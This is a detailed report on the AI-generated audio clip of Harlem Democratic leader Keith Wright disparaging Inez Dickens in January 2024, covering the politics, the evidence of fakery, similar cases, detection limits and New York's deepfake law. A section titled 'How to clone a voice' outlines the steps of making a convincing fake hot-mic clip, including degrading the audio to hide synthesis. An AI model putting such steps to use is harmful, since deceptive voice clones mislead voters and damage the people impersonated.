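# The AI-generated audio of Harlem Democratic leader Keith Wright, January 2024

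## What was the recording, and why did people in Harlem politics believe it?

On Sunday 21 January 2024, a ten-second audio clip circulated among politicians and political staff in Harlem, the historically Black neighbourhood of upper Manhattan. In it, a voice like that of Keith Wright, who leads the Democratic Party in Manhattan, insulted Inez Dickens, who represented Harlem in the State Assembly, the lower house of New York's legislature. Wright said the same day that someone had made the audio with AI. Politico's morning newsletter, New York Playbook, reported it as AI-generated on Tuesday 23 January. Most of what is known about the clip comes from that item, through two outlets that quoted it. *In New York City, an AI-generated audio of a party boss* (Wildstein, 2024) covered the story for the New Jersey Globe, a political news site, and Futurism, a technology site, printed the words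 of the clip.

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Lawyers' definitions, such as the one in *Countdown to Data Privacy Day 2026* (Ayoub, 2026), also stress that the result is convincing. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, made by a model from samples of that person's voice. People can clone their own voices for honest purposes, so a voice clone need not be a deepfake.

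### Wright, Dickens and the post of county leader

A county leader heads a political party's organisation in one New York county. Manhattan is its own county, so Wright leads the Democrats of the whole borough. Manhattan's 70 Democratic district leaders, who are unpaid local party officials, elect the county leader. In the last vote before the clip, on 12 September 2023, 58 of them attended, 51 voted for Wright, who was unopposed, and seven abstained, according to the party's count reported in *Manhattan Democratic Party Boss Has a Target on His Back* (Gelardi, 2023).

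Much of the post's power comes from nominations. The county party picks the nominees for some lower-court judgeships without a primary, and in Manhattan the Democratic nominee usually wins. Its influence over other races is less formal. Gotham Gazette's *Rangel’s Replacement Decided, Other Uptown Races Take Shape*, an account of the 2016 contests in upper Manhattan, says county committees have "major sway in who runs" and in who gets money and backing. A remark from Wright that a sitting legislator was finished would therefore have been taken more seriously than gossip.

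Wright represented Harlem's 70th district in the Assembly for twelve terms, from 1993 to the end of 2016, and has led the Manhattan Democratic Party since 2009 (City & State, *Will Manhattan Democratic Party boss Keith Wright start a political dynasty*, 2024). His father, Bruce Wright, was a well-known judge. Since 2017 Wright has also directed strategy for the government relations arm of Davidoff Hutcher & Citron, a law firm that lobbies the state. Opponents inside the party have repeatedly cited that job in trying to remove him as leader.

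Dickens also comes from a Harlem political family; her father and uncle both sat in the Assembly. She served on the City Council from 2006 to 2017, according to Ballotpedia's *Inez E. Dickens*, and then moved to the Assembly seat Wright was leaving. Wright had endorsed her for it.

### From allies to opponents

Wright and Dickens were on the same side in 2016, when Wright ran to succeed Charles Rangel, who was retiring after 46 years representing Harlem in Congress. Rangel endorsed Wright, but Adriano Espaillat, a state senator with a base among Dominican voters further north, beat him in the Democratic primary by a little more than 1,000 votes, 37 percent to 34 in the unofficial count. DNAinfo's *Keith Wright Concedes Race, Calls for Unity With Rangel and Espaillat* (2016) lists Dickens among Wright's supporters, and Gotham Gazette calls her an active one. Wright took the defeat hard. Eight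 years later, in an interview for City & State's *Keith Wright is still fighting for Harlem* (2024), he could still give the date he had last heard from Espaillat. Espaillat told the magazine that the story of total silence was exaggerated.

By 2023 Wright and Dickens were opponents. When Dickens ran for her old neighbourhood's seat on the City Council, Wright recruited Yusef Salaam to run against her. Salaam was one of the Central Park Five, whom New York had wrongly imprisoned as teenagers. He was living in Georgia and had never held office. Wright's son Jordan managed his campaign. Dickens had more money and the backing of most of the famous names, including Mayor Eric Adams, Rangel, and Espaillat, who had ended Wright's hopes of Congress. She still lost badly. Gothamist's *Harlem shake-up* (2023) reports preliminary results of just over 50 percent for Salaam and 25 percent for Dickens,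 and presents the result as a comeback for Wright.

Inez Dickens's Assembly seat was up for election in 2024. In January a fundraising page appeared for Jordan Wright, who confirmed that it was real. City & State's *Keith Wright’s son plans to run for Inez Dickens’ Assembly seat* (2024) reported on the page and on a rumour in Harlem political circles that Dickens did not plan to run again. Jordan Wright registered with the state elections board on Thursday 18 January. The clip spread that Sunday, and on Monday Dickens announced that she would retire at the end of the year.

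### Ten seconds, line by line

Whoever uploaded the audio labelled it "Harlem NY politics exposed" and described it as a hot-mic moment, meaning that Wright did not know the microphone was on. This description helped make the fake believable, because people expect a hot-mic recording to be short and blunt, to start mid-conversation and to leave out the other speaker. A ten-second fragment with no setting fits that expectation well.

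Futurism quotes 26 words from the recording, taken from Politico. At an ordinary speaking pace they would last about ten seconds, so the quotation is probably all or nearly all of the clip. Futurism also describes the voice as "cursing" Dickens, but the quotation contains no swear words, so either it leaves something out or Futurism was using the word loosely.

The voice begins, "Yeah, she's not running, she's done." This matches the rumour about Dickens's plans that City & State had already printed, so writing the line took no inside knowledge. Anyone who heard the clip on Sunday heard Wright apparently confirming local gossip, and by about Monday afternoon Dickens's decision not to run was news.

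The next line is "I dug her grave and she rolled into it". It most obviously fits the 2023 council race, in which Wright found the challenger, his son ran the campaign, and Dickens lost two to one. A listener could also have taken it as a boast that Jordan Wright's entry had pushed her out of the Assembly. When she retired, her campaign told Amsterdam News (2024), Harlem's Black weekly, that the decision had nothing to do with the candidates against her. None of the coverage of the clip explains the line, so both readings are guesses based on the timing of events.

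"Lazy, incompetent" is vaguer still, since both adjectives are stock political abuse that would fit almost any incumbent. The phrase could echo some public criticism of Dickens, but nobody has connected the recording with the complaints described here. Streetsblog NYC (2023), in an article about her illegally parked car, counted more than 130 floor votes that she had missed in that year's Assembly session by mid-May. She had received a kidney transplant in 2022, which is relevant to any charge of laziness. Gothamist's report on the council race mentions voters who had long complained of seeing too little of their elected representatives.

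The last line, "if it wasn't for her, I'd be in Congress", can only refer to the 2016 primary, the one time Wright came close to a seat in Congress. That makes it odd, because Dickens backed Wright in that race and Espaillat beat him. Perhaps the speaker was meant to be blaming an ally for not doing enough. Or perhaps whoever wrote the line was thinking of the alliances of 2023, when Espaillat was endorsing Dickens, and assumed they were the same in 2016. A politician could hold a private grudge against a supporter, and no report says what Dickens did or failed to do in that campaign beyond backing Wright. The line still has the right names and a real disappointment, which may be all that a listener checks in ten seconds.

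### "I thought it was real"

The best account of how people reacted to the clip comes from Melissa Mark-Viverito, a former Speaker of the City Council, who received it in a group text on the Sunday. She later told Playbook, in remarks that Wildstein quotes, that people now had to question where material comes from, but that this did not occur to her when the audio arrived. "I thought it was real," she said. Mark-Viverito knew the people involved. She had also supported Espaillat against Wright in 2016, which may have made her more willing to believe an unflattering recording of Wright than one of his friends would have been, though she does not say so.

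Politico's explanation, as Futurism relays it, was that the voice sounded like Wright's and that Wright "doesn't shy from cursing and has had political battles with Dickens". City & State calls him a baritone and compares his voice to a stage announcer's, which is distinctive enough for local people to recognize at once. Ben Yee, a district leader from a reform faction, told the magazine that Wright "will actively antagonize" the parts of the party that do not get along with him. The timing also made the recording believable. The Wrights had been on the winning side of a fight with Dickens for months, and a son of the family had just filed for her seat.

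An unnamed consultant told Politico, "It's fake audio of what Keith is really thinking." The remark is a joke and not evidence of what Wright thought, but it shows how a fake can remain persuasive after it is exposed. The consultant accepted that the recording was false but still treated the opinion in it as Wright's.

It was also plausible that a microphone had caught a Harlem politician saying something rash. That spring, someone filmed Dickens saying at a gathering that Harlem's congressional district had been "carved out to be represented by a Black", which many took as a dig at Espaillat. Wright, sitting behind her, shouted "attagirl". The video was genuine. Dickens had to clarify her remarks after a backlash, and Wright stood by the clarification.

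It is hard to say how many people the January clip fooled. Politico's Playbook wrote that it "went mini-viral among Harlem political players" and was believable enough to fool some people. Futurism, retelling the story, wrote that the clip "went viral" and that "many pols were hoodwinked". Politico's more modest wording is closer to the events and deserves more trust, and Mark-Viverito is the only person on record as having believed the clip. The coverage does not identify who first posted it or how many people heard it.

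Wright responded on Facebook that Sunday. He wrote that someone had used AI to fake the recording in the hope of dividing Harlem, and he called the result "misogynist and disrespectful" to Dickens's legacy. He blamed unnamed "outsiders", noted that more than 200,000 Black residents had left the city, and called Dickens "a daughter of Harlem". When she announced her retirement, he praised her again in Manhattan Democrats' *Statement from County Leader Keith L.T. Wright* (2024), calling her a "neighbor, friend, partner and colleague" for whom he had "nothing but respect and admiration". He did not mention the recording in that statement.

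There is no published response from Dickens to the clip. Her retirement came a day after it spread, but the evidence suggests the clip did not cause it. Her retirement had been rumoured before the clip appeared, and her campaign told Amsterdam News that Dickens, who was 75, had been considering it for some time, especially since the transplant. Her own statement was about her years of service and contained no hint of a quarrel.

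### Was it the first of its kind in New York?

Playbook's editors said the Wright clip was the first case they knew of in which an AI voice was used "for nefarious purposes in New York politics". The same item mentioned the fake Biden robocall that *What a bunch of malarkey* (Swenson and Weissert, 2024) describes. The editors' qualified claim holds up reasonably well, but it depends on the word "nefarious", because AI voices had been used in New York politics some months earlier.

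In October 2023 Mayor Adams's office was sending residents recorded calls in which a clone of his voice, made with his consent, spoke Mandarin and other languages he does not know. The city used software from ElevenLabs, and officials put the cost of the calls at about $32,000, according to a New York Times report quoted in Language Log's *More AI shenanigans*. Michigan Public's *Did he really say that?* (2023) treated the calls as a new ethical question for government, since listeners might well conclude that the mayor spoke the language. A critic in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023) called them "a creepy vanity project". Still, the calls carried Adams's own messages and did not impersonate an opponent.

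One of those critics, the privacy advocate Albert Fox Cahn, set a closer precedent three months before the Wright clip. He ran audio from the mayor's podcast through an online text-to-speech tool and published a clip of a fake Adams greeting New Yorkers in Klingon and in an Elvish language. Cahn made the clone without permission and for a political purpose, but he marked it as parody, and the languages would have given it away anyway, so it does not contradict Playbook. It does show that cloning a politician's voice was already easy, since Cahn said that the job took around ten minutes and cost $50.

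A malicious fake had already appeared outside New York. Shortly before the first round of Chicago's mayoral election in February 2023, a social media account styled as a local news outlet posted fake audio of Paul Vallas, a leading candidate, that seemed to make light of police killings. Vallas's campaign denounced it as a fake. The method closely resembles the Harlem case, in which an anonymous source also attributed an unguarded remark to a local politician. Unlike Wright, Vallas was a candidate in an imminent election.

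So Playbook's "first" means the first case in New York that its reporters had heard of. Futurism and Wildstein cite no earlier malicious case there. An undetected fake would not have been counted, however, and one could easily go unnoticed among campaign gossip in private group texts.

### The race for the Assembly seat

The clip was an election deepfake only in a loose sense. Wright was not running for anything; he had left public office in 2016, and the district leaders had re-elected him to his party post four months before the clip. Dickens had not yet declared her plans on the Sunday, so for one day the insults were about an incumbent who might still have run. She never became a candidate in the 2024 race. This matters legally because, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reads New York's election deepfake law, the person who may seek an injunction is a candidate whose "voice or likeness"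 the fake uses.

Jordan Wright was entering a crowded primary and needed the support of the older Harlem Democrats who had stood with Dickens the year before. A recording in which his father gloated over her political downfall could have turned them against him, and it could have hurt his father too. Corey Ortega, a former aide to Keith Wright who had gone over to Espaillat's side, told City & State that central Harlem was the only base the county leader had left, and that he could not risk looking as if he had lost it. The clip could therefore have been used against Jordan Wright in the race, but this does not establish that whoever made it had the race in mind. There were also too many candidates, and Keith Wright had too many enemies, to identify anyone in particular from the motive.

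If the recording was meant to set Dickens against the Wrights, it failed within five weeks. Dickens endorsed Jordan Wright on Saturday 24 February, when he opened his campaign outside the Schomburg Center, a research library of Black culture in Harlem. So did Rangel and two district leaders, Wilma Brown and William Allen, as Amsterdam News (2024) reported. Assemblymember Al Taylor, who had also lost to Salaam in 2023, endorsed him later, and told City & State that he had taken "zings" at Keith Wright and moved past them. In May Wright held a private meeting for district leaders, to which Ortega and others were not invited. The agenda listed talks with both Wright and Dickens, and a whiteboard in the room read "One Harlem Together".

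Jordan Wright won the primary in June and the general election in November, and took the seat on 1 January 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Jordan Wright*. Keith Wright was still county leader in August 2024. That spring, he had been in another dispute with Espaillat, over whether the congressman could remain a district leader. It led to a lawsuit, which the plaintiffs dropped after Espaillat kept the post. City & State covered these feuds at length in two articles that year, one before the primary and one after, but did not mention the recording in either. No published account says the clip affected the endorsements, the primary or Keith Wright's hold on the party.

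## What is the evidence that the recording was fake?

The public evidence that the clip was fake consists mainly of Wright's denial and Politico's report. Wright knew better than anyone whether he had spoken the words, and he denied them on the day they spread. But he had reason to deny them whether or not he had said them, because his son was entering the race for Dickens's seat. Wright also said the clip was made with AI. He could know first-hand that the voice was not his, but he could only infer or learn from someone else that it came from AI rather than a good mimic.

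Politico's report is stronger evidence than a repetition of Wright's denial. Its reporters had access to the clip, according to Futurism, and its Playbook newsletter called the audio AI-generated outright, according to Wildstein. Neither Futurism nor Wildstein explains how Politico reached that conclusion. The reporters may have run the file through detection software, found someone who knew where it came from, or taken Wright's word for it, and the strength of the evidence depends heavily on which they did.

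Mark-Viverito and the unnamed consultant also treated the clip as fake when they spoke to Politico, though neither explained why. Still, Mark-Viverito had no obvious reason to protect Wright, and nobody in the coverage insists that the recording is genuine.

The circumstances also suggest that the recording was fake. No account gives a place, date or occasion for the supposed hot-mic moment. In the line about Congress, the speaker blames a woman who had supported Wright in that race, a mistake Wright would be less likely to make than someone else.

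There is no stronger evidence on the public record. None of the coverage reports a forensic test, identifies who made the clip, or mentions a police inquiry or a platform taking it down, and no public copy is known. These gaps are no reason to think the clip is genuine, because ten seconds of insults about a local legislator would not normally prompt forensic testing, and officials had a more urgent fake to deal with that weekend, the New Hampshire robocall in President Biden's voice.

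### How later accounts changed the story

Gothamist described the episode twice in early 2026, both times while covering the governor's proposal on AI in campaigns. In January it wrote that fraudsters had produced an AI recording of Wright's voice. In a February column it wrote that Wright was "apparently caught on a hot mic", "only for Wright to say it was the work of AI-savvy fraudsters". Radio Catskill credits the column to Walter Wuthmann of the public radio station WNYC.

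The January piece states as fact that the recording was fake, while the February column presents this as Wright's claim. Neither cites new reporting on the clip, and both present it as an example that the governor's office had supplied, so the change in wording does not reflect new evidence. "Apparently" may only describe how the recording first sounded. But someone who first read the story in February could easily conclude that the question was unsettled, because the column omits that Politico had called the audio AI-generated. The column also repeats the uploader's "hot mic" description.

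Both versions contain details with no visible support. They refer to "fraudsters", but Wright wrote of "someone" in his Facebook post, and nobody has established how many people were involved. Both also mention profanity, but the words Politico printed contain none. A note on New York's election law by the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes what is almost certainly the same clip, without naming Wright. It calls the target "an incumbent member of Congress", which Dickens never was, and says the clip "turned out to be AI-generated" as if someone had proved it. Later accounts like these add nothing to the evidence from January 2024.

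### How to clone a voice

Making a clip like this one took little skill by January 2024. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who specialises in digital forensics, said in a Fortune article (2024) that the maker needs 30 seconds of the target's voice, which could come from a voicemail, a social media post or a secret recording. Wright had spent 24 years in the Assembly, so that much of his speech would not have been hard to find.

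The maker then uploads the sample to an online service. In a common design, one part of the model turns the sample into a list of numbers that represents the voice, including its pitch, timbre and accent. A second part uses those numbers and a typed script to predict a spectrogram, which maps how much energy the speech should have at each frequency from moment to moment. A third part converts the spectrogram into a sound wave. The sample can be short because the model has already learned from many other speakers how text becomes speech, so the sample only has to supply what is particular to one person.

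The rest is ordinary editing. The maker can generate the same sentence repeatedly until the tone is right, trim it to start mid-conversation, and add room noise or play it through a cheap speaker. Rough sound makes a supposed hot-mic recording more believable.

AI-generated audio was already cheap in 2023, when Cahn made the $50 parody of Mayor Adams. The parody took ten minutes, but Cahn told the New York Times, in a passage that Language Log reproduces, that "a good chunk of that time" went on spelling out Klingon and Elvish, so an English script would have been quicker. By April 2024, Farid was describing services that were free or cost "a few bucks a month". Nobody has established which tool, if any, produced the Wright clip.

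People are poor at telling AI-generated voices from real ones. Farid's laboratory plays volunteers recordings, half real and half fake, and asks them which are which, so guessing would be right about half the time. When an interviewer on Science Friday asked whether deepfake images and voices had become basically indistinguishable from real ones, Farid agreed and cited this research. The people who received the Wright clip had a harder task in one respect, because nobody had warned them that it might be fake. However, some of them knew Wright personally, while laboratory volunteers usually don't know the speakers.

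### How analysts test a recording

The quickest check is detection software, a model trained on many real and synthetic recordings to tell them apart. It returns a score, which is easy to read too much into because its meaning depends on both the detector's error rate and how plausible it was beforehand that the clip was fake. For example, if a detector is right 90 percent of the time on real and fake recordings alike, and half the clips people submit are fake, then 90 percent of the clips it marks as fake are fake. If only one submitted clip in ten is fake, that figure drops to 50 percent.

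Error rates for methods of detecting AI-generated audio are often missing. Ronin4n6 Labs' undated post *A Forensic Perspective on Detecting AI‑Generated Audio* argues that odd features in a signal are not a forensic method until someone has measured how often they mislead. It also notes that SWGDE, which writes guidance for digital examiners, had no document on synthetic audio. Michigan Public's *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio* (2024) likewise warns that detection software is "no silver bullet".

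Comparing disputed audio with known recordings of the speaker is slower, but an examiner can learn more from it. Forensic Magazine's *When Voices Lie* describes a court case in which the examiner recorded the alleged speaker in a sound-treated room, saying the same keyword as in the disputed audio, "Keishla", three times for comparison. The examiner was checking both whether anyone had edited or generated the file and whether the voice belonged to that person. These are separate questions, because an impressionist's performance would contain no trace of AI but would still not be the person's voice.

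Investigators also look beyond the audio for the original file, the device that made it, the account that first posted it and anyone who was in the room. Farid, in *Why AI-generated audio is so hard to detect*, recommends combining expert analysis with reporting on a recording's origins and critical thinking about its context. Maryland police took roughly this approach in 2024 with a fake recording of a school principal. According to Taipei Times (2024), a University of Colorado professor found "traces of AI-generated content with human editing after the fact", while Farid found that someone had spliced several recordings together with unknown software. These findings differ but are compatible. According to the charging documents, the suspect had also searched for AI tools on the school's network before the audio came out.

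All of these methods would work poorly on a clip like Wright's. Ten seconds of speech contains few breaths and few repeated sounds to compare with a reference recording. Messaging apps and social networks often compress shared audio, which removes fine detail that a detector may rely on and adds new artefacts. Forwarding can also remove the metadata, which records when and how a device made the file. Noise can hide the detail that remains, and a forger may add it for that reason.

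### Twenty detectors and the Vance audio

A supposed leak from March 2025 shows how far such tests can go when analysts have a file. In it, a muffled voice that sounded like Vice President JD Vance complained that Elon Musk was making the administration look bad. TikTok users played it more than two million times, according to 404 Media's *Viral Audio of JD Vance Badmouthing Elon Musk Is Fake*. Vance and his spokesman said it was fake.

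Several outlets tested the recording with commercial software. Lead Stories' *Leaked J.D. Vance Audio With Musk Criticism Is AI* (2025) reports an authenticity score of 9 out of 100 from Hiya. Deepware rated the audio 99 percent likely to be a deepfake, according to Check Your Fact's *Did Vice President JD Vance Say Elon Musk Is 'Making Us Look Bad?'* (2025), and 404 Media's test with Reality Defender returned "likely fake". These results agree, but the tools use different scales, so their results cannot be averaged.

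Writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Abels (2025) reported a broader test in *Why you should be skeptical of that ‘leaked’ audio of JD Vance*. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, isolated the voice from the background noise and ran it through 20 detection algorithms. All 20 leaned towards fake, seven with a higher probability and 13 with a lower one. These results are not independent, because models that learned from similar recordings can make the same mistakes. Subrahmanian concluded only that the audio was likely a fabrication and "possibly" the work of AI.

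FactCheck.org's *Viral Posts Share Phony ‘Leaked’ Audio of Vance Criticizing Musk* (2025) describes how GetReal, a company that analyses manufactured media, examined that clip partly by ear. Its staff found the best copy available, isolated the voice and removed the noise. They judged that the rhythm and intonation were wrong for Vance and that the voice did not sound like his, although they had not done a full biometric comparison. They also found the poor sound quality suspicious, because degrading audio is a common way to hide synthesis. Some accounts on X seem to have added further distortion when they reposted the clip, which would have made those copies harder to analyse.

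PolitiFact rated the claim false based partly on the detectors' results. It also cited the fact that the people who posted the audio never explained how they got it, and that the earliest copies came from accounts that had previously criticised the administration. The source of the Wright clip is also unexplained, and the clip was also promptly denied, but its audio file is not available for testing. Even with a file and 20 detectors, Subrahmanian said only that the other recording was "likely" fake.

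### New Hampshire, Oklahoma and Michigan

The strongest evidence that a recording is fake is an admission from its maker, backed by the original materials, as happened with the Biden robocall that told thousands of New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary of 23 January 2024. Investigators traced the calls to two Texas companies, and the following month Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, came forward to say he had made the audio but not distributed it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Carpenter said that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired him. The evidence included text messages, call logs, payment records and what Carpenter said was the original file from ElevenLabs, according to an NBC News report quoted by the blog Joe.My.God. (2024). The file appeared to be complete and of higher quality than the version the public had heard, which is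 hard to explain unless it came from the source. Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer confirmed paying $150 for the recording.

A jury later acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The verdict does not cast doubt on whether the calls were fake, because Kramer had admitted arranging them, according to Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission had separately fined him $6 million, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

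A case in Oklahoma is closer to Wright's, and no one there came forward as the maker of the audio. In June 2025 State Representative John Waldron was running for chair of the state Democratic Party. The Lost Ogle's *Robo Fail* (2025) reported that on the eve of the party convention, about 100 members, delegates and donors received an anonymous mass text with audio of a voice like Waldron's disparaging two Black Democrats. One was Alicia Andrews, the outgoing chair. A local newspaper had published the audio as a genuine leak and then withdrew the story.

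The Black Wall Street Times (2025) based its retraction on its staff's analysis of three clips and on Resemble.ai, a detector whose makers claim an accuracy of over 90 percent. The third clip had a flat tone and no breaths. The other two had realistic pacing, breathing and emotion, which the newspaper lists as frequent signs of real speech, but its analysts still classed them as synthetic. "Confirmed" is therefore a strong word for the findings of an in-house review and one commercial tool. However, the newspaper was publicly correcting its own mistake, and Andrews, whom the voice had insulted, accepted the result. Waldron told Public Radio Tulsa (2025) that the audio was "of terrible quality" and easy to challenge.

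Waldron won the post and resigned six months later. In April 2026 he confirmed that he had left after using AI to make a video of himself kissing a woman who was considering a run for office. According to Public Radio Tulsa's *Former Oklahoma Democratic Party chair confirms resignation came after AI kissing video* (2026), he said there was "more to the story" and connected it with the fake audio, but he did not say who made the audio.

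Analysis did not settle whether a recording in Michigan was fake. A 25-second clip appeared on Reddit in November 2025 in which a voice identified as that of State Senator Jeremy Moss, a candidate for Congress, said the entire purpose of the campaign was to keep American support for Israel. Aisha Farooqi, a rival in the Democratic primary, reposted it in July 2026. Moss called it "either stitched and edited together or just a complete fabrication". NOTUS's *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a ‘Fabrication’* reported Farooqi's reply that a "simple audio analysis" would confirm the voice.

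*The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race* (Goodwin, 2026) describes what specialists found when the Washington Post asked them to examine the clip. Farid used GetReal's detection model and found no evidence of AI. He also heard no sign of splicing and read the metadata as pointing to an iPhone recording. Henk van Ess, an investigator who specialises in AI-generated content, tried another detector, Hive, which did not flag the clip, and ElevenLabs told him that its software had not made it. However, neither man could authenticate the clip. They had not compared the voice biometrically with Moss's, and nobody had identified the person who recorded it. It is also disputed who first posted the clip. NOTUS attributes the posting to the campaign group Track AIPAC, but the group told the Post that the Reddit forum was an impostor using its name.

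### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage people gain when the existence of deepfakes lets them dismiss a genuine recording as fake. In the Michigan case, Moss has this advantage if the clip is genuine, because the public knows such audio is easy to fabricate and critics cannot quickly refute his denial. If the clip is fake, he is telling the truth, and the specialists' failure to find AI unfairly counts against him. Goodwin does not say which is right. Moss's spokeswoman did not answer when the Post asked about particular statements in the clip. His Republican opponent suggested that the denials might refer to inaccurate captions that one group had added.

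A clearer candidate in Goodwin's article is Randy Fine, a Republican congressman from Florida. A surveillance camera filmed him going through a voter's mailbox. His office first confirmed that the video showed him, but he later told a reporter that "it might have been an AI video". Such denials are easy to make, and honest ones sound much the same. On 4 December 2026, Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass called a circulating clip of her voice an AI-generated fake, according to Newsroom America.

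Wright's denial in 2024 had the same form, but forensic evidence cannot show whether his case involved a liar's dividend. An examiner would have to determine whether the recording was genuine, which requires the file, and no copy is public. Someone who was in the Sunday group text may still have one on a phone. Even if a detector found no sign of AI in that copy, the recording could be a genuine remark, a clone that the software missed or a human impression, and ten seconds of compressed audio might not be enough to tell which.

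## How was the case used in arguments over deepfake laws, and would those laws have covered it?

Two days after the clip spread, it was used as an example in an argument for legislation. On 23 January 2024, Wildstein reported the episode to New Jersey readers and then turned to a bill by Louis Greenwald, the majority leader of the state's Assembly, that would make deceptive AI audio and video in political campaigns a crime. Wildstein made this connection himself. Greenwald's remarks in the article date from May 2023, before the clip appeared, when he had illustrated his case by sending the New Jersey Globe an opinion piece written by AI.

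Greenberg Traurig used the clip in May 2024 to introduce a note on New York's new election deepfake law. The firm, which mistook Dickens for a member of Congress, presented the clip as an example of material that voters struggle to recognise as fake. The law had already passed, so the note is not evidence of why legislators wanted the law.

The most prominent use came in January 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul proposed banning some political deepfakes and her office cited the Wright recording as an example of the harm. According to Gothamist's report, *NY Gov Hochul wants to ban AI images in political campaigns*, her office also cited the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire and a wave of automated calls in 2020 that falsely told thousands of New Yorkers that their mail-in votes would go to the police. Both sets of calls were meant to frighten or mislead people out of voting, and Hochul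 proposed a separate offence for that. The Wright recording instead illustrated how a fake private remark can damage a politician's relationships. The memorandum explaining the ban to legislators, which New York State published with the budget, mentions no incidents.

### Did the clip influence the 2024 law?

No account of the 2024 law says that the clip influenced it, and the timing is inconclusive. Hochul presented her budget on 16 January 2024, five days before the clip, according to a photo caption in Washington Examiner's *Hochul proposes banning ‘deceptive’ AI used in misleading advertisements*. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported her AI proposals on 15 February, 25 days after the clip. The date her staff drafted them is not public.

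The governor's announcement, which Long Island Life & Politics reprinted, mentioned "recent, high-profile incidents involving unauthorized uses of AI and deepfakes". This could include the Wright clip, but it fits the Biden robocall better because that was national news. New York legislators were already working on the issue. Axios counted 65 draft AI bills in the state, and an Assembly bill from the same two-year session, listed on LegiScan as *NY A07106*, would have required disclaimers on synthetic political media. The Wright clip may have added a local example to existing arguments for regulation.

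### What the 2024 rule requires

The New York legislature passed a disclosure rule in April 2024 as part of the state budget. The rule allows manipulated political media but requires a label saying that it is manipulated. It is in section 14-106 of the Election Law, which deals with political communications. A bill by State Senator Kristen Gonzalez revised the rule that June, and AGORA's *New York SB 9678 (Materially Deceptive Media in Political Communications)* (2024) dates the bill's enactment to 28 June.

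The rule applies to "materially deceptive media", which can be an image, video, audio or text. The statute, as FindLaw prints it, sets three conditions, and the material must meet all of them:

- a reasonable person could not tell it from reality by looking or listening;
- it depicts something that did not happen, or significantly alters something that did;
- someone created or changed it with software, AI or other technological means.

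AI is therefore not essential, and a misleading edit made with ordinary audio software could qualify.

Anyone who distributes or publishes a political communication containing such media must disclose the manipulation if they have "actual knowledge" that it is deceptive. In audio, a voice must say that the recording "has been manipulated" at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes in a long recording. Spoken labels at the start and end of the ten-second Wright clip would have defeated its purpose by telling listeners that it was not a genuine hot-mic recording.

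The June revision added the words "actual knowledge". The marked-up draft in LegiScan's *NY S09678* (2024) shows that the April version covered anyone who "knows or should know" that the material was deceptive. That version could have applied to careless distributors as well as dishonest ones. Broadcasters had a clear interest in the change because federal law forbids stations to edit or label advertisements that a candidate's own committee buys. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *Governor Hochul Signs New “Deceptive” Political AI Legislation* welcomed the revision for deferring to that law and for holding stations responsible only for what they actually know.

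Satire and parody are exempt. A news organisation may carry a fake if it makes clear that its authenticity is in question, so Politico could lawfully have published the Wright audio with its story. Stations that sell airtime are exempt if they have told buyers about the labelling requirement. Platforms and websites are exempt for the "initial dissemination" of material that someone else supplied. The April version required them to make a good-faith effort to check such material first, but the June revision removed that condition.

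Only a candidate "whose voice or likeness appears" in the unlabelled media can sue. The candidate can ask a court to stop the distribution and award legal costs, but the provision does not mention damages. Courts must give these cases priority, and must grant early relief before an election if the candidate will probably win and a workable remedy exists. The candidate must prove the use of materially deceptive media by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

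### Applying the rule to the Wright clip

If the revised rule had been in force on 21 January 2024, a clip made with a voice clone would almost certainly have been materially deceptive media, because by Wright's account the outburst never happened, and the recording convinced Mark-Viverito. A human impression would be harder to classify. An impressionist who speaks into a phone uses technology only to record, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as creating the audio by "technological means". Wright could testify that he never spoke the words, but Politico's unexplained finding would add little in court without the file or a witness.

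It is less certain that the clip was a "political communication". The Election Law does not define the term, and Greenberg Traurig understands it to mean advertisements, flyers and other material that campaigns or committees use. The rest of section 14-106 supports this reading, since it deals with campaign filings and "Paid for by" notices. The clip has no known connection to a campaign, committee or payment. But the disclosure rule applies to any "person", and the voice discussed whether an incumbent would run again, which is political in the everyday sense. The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, because the broader one would extend the labelling duty to private texts among friends about politics.

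If the clip did qualify, the person who made and posted it plainly had actual knowledge that it was fake. But the provision has no procedure for identifying an anonymous uploader, so Wright would have needed a court order for the platform's records to find that person. He could not simply have sued the platform for carrying the upload, because of the exemption for initial dissemination. The word "initial" might mean that a platform could be liable if it kept the clip online after learning that it was fake, but section 14-106 also leaves in place Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

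People who forwarded the clip on Sunday would mostly not have been liable. Someone who believed it, as Mark-Viverito did, had no actual knowledge that it was fake. Even the April wording might not have applied to them. Its definition covers only fakes that a reasonable person cannot distinguish from reality, so a listener who "should have known" would have needed a warning from outside the recording, such as Wright's Facebook post. Under the June wording, a person who had read the post could still say that they did not believe Wright, though this would have been harder to maintain after Politico's report on Tuesday.

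The duty to label now depends on actual knowledge, but the clause on lawsuits still refers to distributors who "knew or should have known". A court could conclude that a distributor without actual knowledge has not violated the law and so cannot be sued. It could also decide that once a clip's maker has broken the labeling rule, a candidate may sue to stop careless distributors from spreading it.

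Wright's main obstacle would have been that he was probably not a candidate. For this part of the Election Law, New York State Senate's *Section 14-100* (2018) defines a candidate as someone who seeks a public office or "party position" that voters fill at an election, including a primary. New York State Senate's *Section 1-104* (2023) limits party positions to party committee member and convention delegate. County leader is neither, and ordinary voters do not elect the county leader. Wright might have qualified if he was also seeking a committee seat in a coming primary, but no coverage of the clip mentions such a bid.

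Article 17 of the Election Law counts people seeking a "party office" as candidates, according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Election Law*. The article containing the deepfake rule uses narrower wording, which suggests that the legislature left out party offices deliberately, or at least that a judge should not casually read them into it. Even the wider definition would not have helped Wright much, since he already held his party post and was not seeking it in January.

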